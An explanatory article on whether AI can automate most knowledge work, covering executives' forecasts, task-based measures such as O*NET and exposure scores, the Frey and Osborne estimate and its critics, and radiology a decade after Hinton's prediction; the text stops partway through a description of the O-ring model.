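# Can AI automate most knowledge work? The tests used since 2016 and what they show

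## Knowledge work, tasks and what "automated" can mean

Knowledge work is work whose main material and product is information. It includes analysis, writing, programming, design, law, accounting and administration. Software has been taking over parts of it for decades, and few people now add up columns of figures by hand. Since 2016, and far more often since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, researchers, company heads and commentators have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon do most of what is left. These predictions are hard to check because the people making them rarely say what would count as "most", or what AI would have to do for a piece of work to count as "automated".

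### Two forecasts and their deadlines

Two forecasts by heads of AI businesses are specific enough to be proved wrong. The earlier is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that within one to five years, meaning between May 2026 and May 2030, AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment up to between 10 and 20 percent. The reporters paraphrased Amodei here instead of quoting him.

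In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei restated the forecast that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in one to five years. Later in the essay he wrote of the same jobs being "disrupted", a much weaker claim. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He said the window was wide because companies adopt technology slowly, and he expected AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years.

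Amodei's tone has varied since. Fortune (2026) reported that at a press briefing in May 2026 he cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may want so much more of it that the total effort put into it grows. In a policy essay the following month, he wrote of "a decent possibility" that AI causes "significant enduring job loss" whatever companies do to prevent it.

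Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a broader claim with a much shorter deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that he predicted "a human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He listed lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that in 12 to 18 months "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI". That puts the deadline between February and August 2027. Fortune (2026) took him to mean that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were "out of luck", which is a claim about jobs rather than tasks.

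In June 2026 Suleyman objected to that reading. He told a podcast of the technology site The Verge that he had meant tasks, and that automating them "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all". He had indeed said "tasks" in February, but his claim had also changed. The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* quoted his examples, which were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a slide deck. He now described the result as work done "faster and more efficiently", which would leave a lawyer, for example, still doing the work.

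A third version of Suleyman's forecast followed on 7 December 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, reported his prediction that AI will "exceed human-level performance" on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". Suleyman had changed "most, if not all" to "many, if not most", and the deadline was as much as a year and a half later. He had also replaced "fully automated" with a claim about how well models perform, which leaves open whether anyone lets them do the work alone.

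### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

Suleyman was talking about tasks and Amodei about jobs. A task is one unit of work with a recognisable result, such as preparing a price quote. An occupation consists of many tasks. Lee (2026), in *Position*, added a level between them, the workflow, which is a chain of tasks in which each feeds into the next.

Researchers who want to count tasks usually start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists short task statements for each occupation, often a couple of dozen, each built on a verb. The list for wholesale sales representatives includes quoting prices and terms, answering customers' questions about products, and preparing contracts. Workers and occupational experts rate how important each task is and how often it comes up, but they do not record how many hours it takes.

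Each O*NET task statement belongs to a single occupation, but many occupations involve much the same work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the statements into 18 broader work activities. "Analysis", for example, means drawing conclusions from evidence, and "record-keeping" means setting up, updating or retrieving official records.

A list of tasks leaves out the context that determines how each task should be done. Hua and colleagues note that compiling a table of figures from a stack of reports may be the last step of an analysis or a check within an audit, with different standards for each. They also argue that knowledge work is complete only when the next person can inspect it and use it. By that standard, a correct figure with no source is incomplete, because a reviewer cannot verify it. The Irish Times complained more bluntly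 in *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) that predictions of imminent automation "reveal an underappreciation of what other people's jobs entail".

### From "could help" to "fewer people employed"

In the strict sense, automation means that AI completes a task to the required standard without a human doing or correcting the work. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does, directs or corrects it. In public debate, people use "automated" for both, and for several other things.

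Suppose an account manager works for a firm that sells industrial pumps. A customer emails to ask for forty pumps, delivered to two sites. The manager picks the model, confirms the quantity, looks up the price, applies the discount this customer has negotiated, finds a delivery date and adds the payment terms. The quote takes 40 minutes, and the manager writes ten of them a week. (All the figures for this firm are invented.)

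The weakest standard is whether AI could speed the task up. Economists call this exposure, and exposure scores for occupations estimate it. If a chatbot could cut the time needed for the quote from 40 minutes to 20, the task is exposed, even if the manager still handles every step and nobody at the firm has ever used a chatbot.

A somewhat stronger standard is that AI produces a useful draft. It lays out the quote and writes the covering note, then the manager enters the right discount and corrects the delivery date. This is augmentation, and Suleyman's June account of his forecast fits it well.

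The next standard is output that the manager can use without edits, such as a quote she reads and sends unchanged. GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with that of other professionals without knowing which is which, comes close to this standard. But a quote from the pump firm can look finished and still be wrong, for example because it uses last year's prices. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). In one task, the AI has to write a script that uploads a list of users to online storage. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list, so a file of made-up users would pass. In 13 of the 25 public tasks that they audited, output with wrong data could pass every test.

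One good quote is little evidence that the next will be good, so the fourth standard is reliability. AI must get the task right nearly every time, across repeated attempts and small variations, such as a customer who writes "same as last time, but 50". Small error rates add up across the quote's six entries (model, quantity, price, discount, delivery date, terms). If AI gets each one right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, the whole quote is right about 94 percent of the time (0.99⁶). At ten quotes a week, that means two or three faulty ones a month.

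Somebody has to catch those, which brings in supervision: the human time spent instructing AI, checking its output and repairing it. The fifth standard is that the task is cheaper with AI once supervision is counted. In terms of time alone, AI saves work only if

instructing + checking + (share of faulty quotes × repair time) < time by hand.

Suppose the manager needs 3 minutes to instruct the AI, 10 to check the quote and 30 to fix a faulty one. If 6 percent of quotes are faulty, the average is about 15 minutes per quote, against 40 by hand. But if the only way to check a quote is to reopen the price list, the discount agreement and the stock system, checking may take 35 minutes, which raises the average to about 40 even though the AI is just as accurate. If the firm skips the checking and a wrong quote costs it $1,000 on average, errors cost $60 per quote, more than the roughly $33 it pays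 for 40 minutes of the manager's time at $50 an hour.

Even a task that AI does well and cheaply may stay with people, so a sixth standard is whether employers actually hand it over. Lee distinguishes what AI systems can do from what people use them for, and attributes the difference to reasons including cost, missing data, rules about who may decide what, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. The pump firm, for example, may not want its discount agreements in an outside company's system. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers found actual adoption was a fraction of what the tools could do. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar "bloodbath"* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted a related observation by the company's Peter McCrory that Claude does not handle all the tasks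 of any job in O*NET. That covers only one company's models, so it understates what AI as a whole does, but handling some of a job's tasks is far from eliminating the job. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argued more generally that no milestone reached in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The strongest standard is that fewer people have the job, and meeting the other standards does not guarantee this. If the pump firm has six account managers, together they spend about forty hours a week quoting by hand, which is one full-time job. The firm can give all the quoting to AI and employ five managers, or keep six and have them visit more customers.

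Amodei accepts that this second outcome has been the norm. In his January essay, he describes how farm machinery first made parts of the work more efficient, then took over whole parts of it while farmers' wages kept rising, and cut farm employment steeply only once machines did nearly everything. He expects AI to be different because it is arriving faster, it covers most of the abilities that displaced workers would take to another job, and developers can find whatever it does badly and train the next model on that. These are serious reasons to expect job losses, but Anthropic's own 2026 study of the labour market found "limited evidence that AI has affected employment to date".

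Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, published in September 2026, show how far the last two standards can diverge. In the middle scenario, which the company calls "substantial", AI performs half of all knowledge work, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. Yet white-collar employment in that scenario falls by only about 4 percent, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported; in the "extreme" scenario it falls by more than 20 percent. These are model results, not observations, but predictions that AI will do half of knowledge work and that nearly all office workers will keep their jobs could both turn out to be right.

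The order from weak to strong is only rough. A company may hand over a task that AI often gets wrong if the mistakes do little harm. It may also cut staff when AI only produces useful drafts, since five people with good drafts can sometimes do the work of six.

### Most tasks, by what count?

Breadth is the range of real work tasks that a claim or a test covers. It is independent of reliability and supervision. Payroll software is highly reliable at a narrow job, while a chatbot will attempt almost any office task but may need constant supervision. Suleyman's "most, if not all, professional tasks" is a very broad claim, and whether it comes true depends on how one counts tasks.

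In another invented case, a sales office employs two clerks at $25 an hour, an account manager at $50 and a director at $100. Each works 40 hours a week, and AI fully automates the routine tasks in each role.

| Role | Tasks automated | Weekly hours automated | Weekly wages for those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clerks | 7 of 8 | 68 of 80 | $1,700 of $2,000 |
| Account manager | 6 of 10 | 12 of 40 | $600 of $2,000 |
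| Director | 2 of 8 | 4 of 40 | $400 of $4,000 |
| Whole office | 15 of 26 (58%) | 84 of 160 (53%) | $2,700 of $8,000 (34%) |

AI has automated most of the office's tasks by number, just over half by hours, and about a third by wages. It has automated six of the account manager's ten tasks, but those six took up less than a third of her week. She spends the rest talking to customers and negotiating. The first column, the number of tasks, can be counted from O*NET's task lists. The second requires figures for hours, which O*NET does not hold and researchers must estimate or collect separately.

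The count also changes once automation begins. When AI takes over the quotes, the manager fills the free hours with other work, so a survey of her week a year later would include no quoting to automate. Lichtenberg quoted Amodei making the same point, that when AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining tenth "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". A forecast about "most tasks" can therefore be tested only against a list of tasks fixed at the time of the forecast, which neither Amodei nor Suleyman provided.

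## Jobs at risk: from the 47 percent estimate to exposure scores

The best-known estimate of how many jobs computers could take over rests on a fixed list, the occupations in the 2010 edition of O*NET. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University gave each occupation a probability of being automated. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they concluded that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk". By the time the journal version of the same title came out in 2017, other researchers had already applied the scores to Finland, Germany and Europe as a whole.

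### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne began by arguing that machine learning could already automate almost any task for which enough data existed, unless the task involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks". The first was perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered home. The second was creative intelligence, the ability to produce ideas that are both new and valuable. The third was social intelligence, which people need for negotiating, persuading and caring. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace people within a decade or two in work that depended heavily on any of these.

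They and a group of machine learning researchers then labelled 70 occupations by hand, using 1 for automatable and 0 for not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. For each one, they read O*NET's tasks and job description and asked whether the best existing equipment could do the work, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they judged all its tasks automatable. Accountants, paralegals and loan officers got a 1, while lawyers, chief executives and physicists got a 0.

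That left 632 occupations without a label. To score them, Frey and Osborne described all 702 occupations with nine O*NET ratings, each tied to one of the bottlenecks. The ratings include finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. For each occupation, the classifier combines the nine ratings into one number, *f*, and converts it into a probability:

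P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and an *f* of 2 gives about 88 percent. An occupation scores high if its ratings resemble those of the occupations labelled 1. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, can also pick up interactions, for example if originality matters only in jobs that involve little negotiation.

To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about nine times in ten. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. If they mislabelled accountants in the same way as loan officers, the test could not reveal the error.

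In the last step, Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability of automation was above 0.7, and added up the jobs in those occupations. These made up 47 percent of the 138 million jobs they covered, or about 65 million. Another 19 percent of jobs were at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

This method counts either all the jobs in an occupation or none of them. Drivers of heavy trucks scored 0.79 and are all in the 47 percent, while drivers of light trucks scored 0.69 and are all left out, although the researchers had labelled that occupation automatable. Waiters are included because the classifier gave them 0.94. The researchers had labelled them not automatable, but Frey and Osborne let the classifier's scores override labels that did not fit the general pattern.

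Knowledge work appeared at both ends of the ranking. Data entry workers, insurance underwriters and tax preparers scored 0.99, and accountants 0.94. Writers, mathematicians and application developers scored below 0.05.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent referred to jobs that might become technically possible to automate "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also ignored new jobs and cases in which automating part of a job frees the worker to do something else.

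Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Frey and Osborne invited a stronger reading by suggesting that the probabilities could be treated as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon". Others soon dropped the paper's qualifications. Even three of its critics, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, summarised the finding as 47 percent of people working in jobs that computers could do "within the next 10 to 20 years".

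### From whole occupations to individual jobs

The main objection to Frey and Osborne's method was that it treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Arntz and colleagues, who raised it, instead used the Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do in their own jobs. The survey covers many members of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of mostly rich countries.

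Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores and modelled how they relate to the tasks that American workers reported in a survey, and to details such as education and income. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker began with several possible scores. The researchers estimated the relationship, gave more weight to whichever of a worker's possible scores fitted best, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. They then used the model to predict a score for each individual worker.

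With the same 70 percent cut-off, the share of American jobs at risk fell from 47 percent to 9 percent. The share also averaged 9 percent across 21 countries, from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but according to Arntz and colleagues, only 24 percent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 92 percent, the figure is 4 percent.

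The fall from 47 to 9 percent probably overstates the error in the earlier estimate. Bookkeepers may talk to colleagues without the work requiring it, and if software kept the accounts, some of those conversations would have no purpose. Also, when a model predicts scores from the features of a job, its predictions are usually less extreme than the scores it was fitted to, so fewer of them pass a high cut-off. Real differences between workers in the same occupation would also reduce the number above the cut-off, and it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from each cause.

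A later OECD study, *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018), produced an estimate between the two. It used the same survey, with finer occupational categories and measures closer to Frey and Osborne's original bottlenecks, and found 14 percent of jobs at high risk across 32 countries. That is more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). National figures ranged from under 7 percent in Norway to over a third in Slovakia.

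Nedelkoska and Quintini gave a further 32 percent of jobs a 50 to 70 percent chance of automation. If they had set the cut-off for high risk at 50 percent instead of 70, their headline figure would have been 46 percent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's. The match is partly luck, since the countries and methods differ, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on a cut-off that nobody derived from evidence about when jobs disappear.

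In *A Future That Works* (2017), the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, assessed the individual activities within each occupation rather than whole jobs. It found that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do, but that under 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of such activities. In about 60 percent of occupations, at least 30 percent of the activities could be automated.

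### One set of task scores, six answers

Most of the differences between these figures could arise even if everyone agreed about what machines can do. For example, an insurer's claims department might have six clerks and four adjusters, who each work 40 hours a week. Suppose everyone agrees that machines can enter data, send standard letters and check claims against the policy, but can't calm angry customers or negotiate settlements.

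The clerks share a job title but divide the work unevenly. They spend 40, 32, 32, 26, 24 and 18 hours a week on automatable tasks, an average of 72 percent of their time. Each adjuster spends 7 hours a week on such tasks.

| What counts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least 10% automatable work | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Jobs in occupations averaging at least 70% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Hours of automatable work | 200 of 400 | 50% |
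| Individual jobs with at least 70% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Individual jobs that are entirely automatable | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Occupations that are entirely automatable | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The second row resembles Frey and Osborne's count because both apply one score to everyone with the same job title. The fourth resembles the count by Arntz and colleagues, and the third and last rows resemble McKinsey's two figures. Lowering the cut-off for individual jobs from 70 to 60 percent would raise the count in the fourth row from three jobs to five. All six results are correct, but the insurer can't use any of them to work out how many people it will employ next year.

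Journalists often reported estimates of how many jobs could be automated as forecasts of job losses, which the estimates did not measure. The OECD called 14 percent of jobs "highly automatable", and Robotics and Automation News ran the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018). IZA World of Labor made the same substitution when it reported that fewer people were "likely to lose their jobs" than previously suspected.

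### What happened to the jobs at high risk

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) checked whether the organisation's earlier risk scores, based on survey data from 2012, had predicted changes in employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. It sorted workers into 38 occupational groups. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of the groups and 18 percent in the safer half.

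Occupations with higher risk scores tended to fare worse, but a typical "high-risk" occupation grew slowly instead of shrinking. There were also large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, at 50 percent, but their numbers grew faster than those of any other group except information technology professionals.

Results for office work were mixed. "Other clerical support workers", a residual category of office staff, shrank the most, by 13.5 percent. General and keyboard clerks, whose risk was slightly above average, grew a little faster than the average for all groups. Clerks who handle figures and stock records grew more slowly.

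Countries with a higher overall risk did not have slower employment growth. The OECD suggests that automation may have made goods and services cheaper, raising demand and creating work elsewhere. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference between occupations was due to automation, since ageing populations, for example, would have increased the number of health workers anyway. It also ended three years before chatbots came into wide use, so it is a weak test of predictions about writing, analysis or programming.

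### Exposure: could AI halve the time?

Chatbots also cast doubt on the 2013 ranking. They run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and are good at writing and programming, work that Frey and Osborne had ranked among the safest. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, from OpenAI and elsewhere, therefore built a new score in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They rated each O*NET task by whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

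They sorted tasks into three main categories:

- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but it could with software built around it, such as a connection to company records.
- **E0, no exposure:** neither would halve the time.

At the pump firm from the previous section, writing a covering letter would be E1. Preparing the price quote would probably be E2, because the model would need access to the price list, the customer's discount and the stock system. Walking round a customer's plant to look at a broken pump would be E0.

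Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three exposure scores for each occupation. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, the middle one adds E2 tasks at half weight, and the highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 4 are E1, 10 are E2 and 6 are E0, its scores are 20, 45 and 70 percent.

The 2023 paper estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. In the *Science* version, only 1.8 percent of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed to simple chatbots alone. Including existing and likely future software raised that share to just over 46 percent.

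Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged the tasks from their written descriptions, and nobody timed the work itself. The human raters had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, but they were not specialists in the occupations they rated. For E2, they also had to imagine software that often did not yet exist.

With that software included, the human raters marked every task of mathematicians and writers as exposed. Frey and Osborne had given both occupations a probability of automation below 5 percent. The technology had changed a great deal in ten years, but the criteria had also changed. In 2013 an occupation counted as automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks, while in 2023 a task counted as exposed if a person using the technology could finish it in half the time.

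The newer standard is much weaker because a task can count as exposed when AI only halves the time it takes. Suppose AI does exactly that for every exposed task, and all tasks in a job take equally long. In a 40-hour week, a worker with 10 percent of tasks exposed then saves two hours, and a worker with half of them exposed saves ten. Even if every task is exposed, 20 hours of human work remain. In practice AI might save far more than half the time on some tasks, but exposure scores do not distinguish a 50 percent saving from the 100 percent saving that automation requires.

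Exposure scores can also understate what AI does. A task on which AI saves 40 percent of the time counts as unexposed, and the 2023 ratings predate AI agents that can work through many steps on their own. Lee's broader criticism is that the larger effects may come when firms reorganise whole workflows, and these effects are hard to infer from scores for separate tasks.

Articles about exposure studies have often failed to distinguish between speeding up work and replacing the worker. For instance, the headline of Angelo's 2026 article on Anthropic's research referred to jobs that AI "could potentially replace", but the study measured only exposure and use.

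### Predicted exposure and observed use

Since 2025, AI companies have been able to compare predicted exposure with actual use, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Their researchers use AI to match large samples of conversations to O*NET's tasks.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an early study of this kind by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, analysed about four million conversations with Claude. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, but for at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4 percent. Programming and writing made up almost half of all use.

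The same study classed 57 percent of the conversations as augmentation, in which the user and Claude worked on something together, and 43 percent as automation. "Automation" here means only that the user delegated the task with little back-and-forth, which is looser than the strict sense. Nobody can tell from a conversation log whether the user later rewrote the result or threw it away.

Microsoft researchers similarly studied 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that the occupations where AI was most applicable largely matched those Eloundou and colleagues had rated most exposed. So the exposure scores predict reasonably well where people will use AI, but they are much worse at predicting how much of the work people will use it for.

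Anthropic's 2026 study of the labour market measured that second gap. It combined the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with data on how people use Claude at work, and gave more weight to tasks that users handed over entirely than to tasks Claude only helped with. According to the ratings, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed use of Claude covered only 33 percent.

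Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to slow adoption, which would mean that use will rise towards the predicted level as companies adapt. But the gap would also appear if the raters had overestimated what AI can do, and people had tried it on these tasks and given up. Some of the gap must also come from workers who use other companies' models. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, and usage data from one company cannot show how much each contributes.

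A more direct test is to give AI the tasks and ask people who do such work for a living to judge the results. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The workers rated 60 percent of the output, across old and new models, as usable without edits.

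## Radiology after the 2016 prediction that it would be automated

Exposure scores describe many occupations at one moment, while radiology has a prediction with a deadline and ten years of evidence to check it against. Radiology is the branch of medicine in which doctors interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the prediction in 2016 at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference in Toronto.

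Data Skeptic, a data science podcast, quoted Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said this was because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and compared them to the cartoon coyote "that's already over the edge of the cliff". The New Republic also quoted his qualification, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The two deadlines were therefore 2021 and 2026.

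The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalled that the two other AI pioneers on stage, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, did not object. Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could do, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, what the law allows and how many scans patients need.

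### What Hinton says he got wrong

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images.

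Hinton gave a fuller account in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked that cheaper scan reading leads to more scans. He had also misjudged the job, because his model of a radiologist was a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He called himself "way early" and predicted that AI would eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases".

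In 2016, AI was expected to outperform radiologists. In 2025, it was expected to work with them, and in June 2026, to read nearly all the images while radiologists did other things.

### Approved tools and their accuracy

AI tools for radiology are now common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared 1,357 AI devices by early December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reported a total of about 1,600 by September 2026, with radiology the largest field. In May 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* in The New York Times put radiology's share at about three-quarters.

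FDA clearance is weak evidence that a device helps patients. Most makers get clearance by showing that their device is similar to one already on the market. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three devices had been tested in studies of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

On accuracy alone, the best recent result comes close to what Hinton predicted. In September 2026, *Science* published a study of DAMO RADAR, a model that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou developed it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) that RADAR's average accuracy in a reading test was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists, and that the other three, all senior doctors, scored higher than RADAR.

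In a larger test on 39,160 cases from the developers' own setting, RADAR had an average AUC of 0.913. This means that, given one scan with a condition and one without, RADAR ranked the scan with the condition higher about 91 times in 100. Frey and Osborne ran the same kind of ranking test on their classifier.

The study also tested RADAR as an assistant. Radiologists who used it detected 10 percent more of the abnormalities and took 30.7 percent less time per scan. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, wants AI to keep augmenting radiologists' work in this way rather than automate it. She proposes that the doctor read each scan first, the AI check it, and the doctor then examine any disagreement. This order may catch more disease, but it would save little or no time.

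### More radiologists, with higher pay

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year.

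Growth has been faster at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. It employed about 260 radiologists in 2016 and now employs more than 400, while also using more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

Training has expanded too. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported that American programmes offered 1,478 radiology places in 2026, 5 percent more than the year before, although fewer people applied. It is unclear whether AI had anything to do with the fall in applicants. In earlier years, the doctor in training who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

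Britain also has 32 percent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Yet 36 percent of radiology departments had a hiring freeze at some point in 2025, up from 19 percent in 2024, AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reported. The shortfall is measured against patients' needs, so it does not guarantee radiologists jobs if hospitals lack the money to hire them.

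### Why better image reading did not shrink the profession

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Gans cites an estimate by the writer Deena Mousa that diagnosis takes about a third of radiologists' time. They spend the rest overseeing examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and deciding how to scan patients. Some also carry out procedures. These other tasks explain why the occupation still exists, but not why it has grown, because if AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists.

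Most radiology AI models check one type of image for one finding, such as a lung nodule on a chest scan. Mousa wrote that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models, and know what to ask each one, to cover even a modest share of a day's cases. RADAR covers 146 conditions, far more than a typical model, but only in the abdomen.

Models can also lose accuracy at a new hospital, because they learn from images made with particular scanners, settings and groups of patients, and some of the learned patterns may not hold elsewhere. RADAR's average AUC fell slightly, from 0.913 to about 0.895, at eight outside centres, though each centre tested only 68 to 136 of the conditions, so the two figures are not fully comparable. An average can also hide poor results on rare diseases, which have few training examples. Developers can retrain a model to correct such weaknesses, but Mousa notes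 that in the United States a retrained model needs new approval.

Small error rates also add up, as they did across the six entries of the pump firm's quote. Suppose a model checks each scan for 146 conditions and has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm for each one. If the errors are independent, about 77 percent of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁶). Someone then has to decide which alarms to ignore. Nina Kottler, an AI specialist at a radiology company, told Knowable Magazine that the radiologist should accept the AI's finding whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong, without knowing in advance which it is.

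Law and insurance keep a doctor involved even where the AI is accurate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Medicare and Medicaid, the US government's health insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. It is also unclear who would be liable if AI missed a diagnosis. Mousa adds that insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty model could harm many patients in the same way, while a doctor's mistake usually harms one. These rules do more to preserve the doctor's final approval than the hours of work behind it. If doctors trusted AI enough to approve a report in two minutes, they would still meet the legal requirement, and far fewer doctors could handle the same work.

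The remaining mechanism, which Hinton now puts first, is the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper reading can lead to more scans. Employment then depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call its elasticity. If a 10 percent fall in price leads people to buy more than 10 percent more, demand is elastic, and the extra work can outweigh the labour saved on each unit. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the opposite case, in which ten workers who each make one calculator a day learn to make ten each. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs.

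By a rough calculation, growing demand could soon absorb the time AI saves in radiology. If AI cuts reading time by 30.7 percent, as in the RADAR study, and reading is a third of the job, a radiologist saves about 10 percent of her total time. About 11 percent more scans, with her other work growing in step, would fill that time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census* reports that British demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8 percent in 2024, while the workforce grew by 4.7 percent. Demand growth of 8 percent a year would use up a one-off saving of this size in about a year and a half.

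Much of that growth would have happened without AI, because populations are ageing and more people in the United States have gained health insurance. Demand grew faster than the workforce, but the figures don't show that cheaper reading of scans caused this. Hospitals also need technologists to operate the scanners, so a shortage of them limits how many extra scans cheaper reading can bring. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for a labour market its size, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

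### The O-ring argument

Economists have a more general explanation of why automating part of a job can make the worker more valuable. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modelled work in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the whole product. David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, arguing that making some steps more reliable or cheaper "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

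Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, turned this into a model of AI and jobs. A job has *n* tasks, and its output is the quality of each task multiplied together:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

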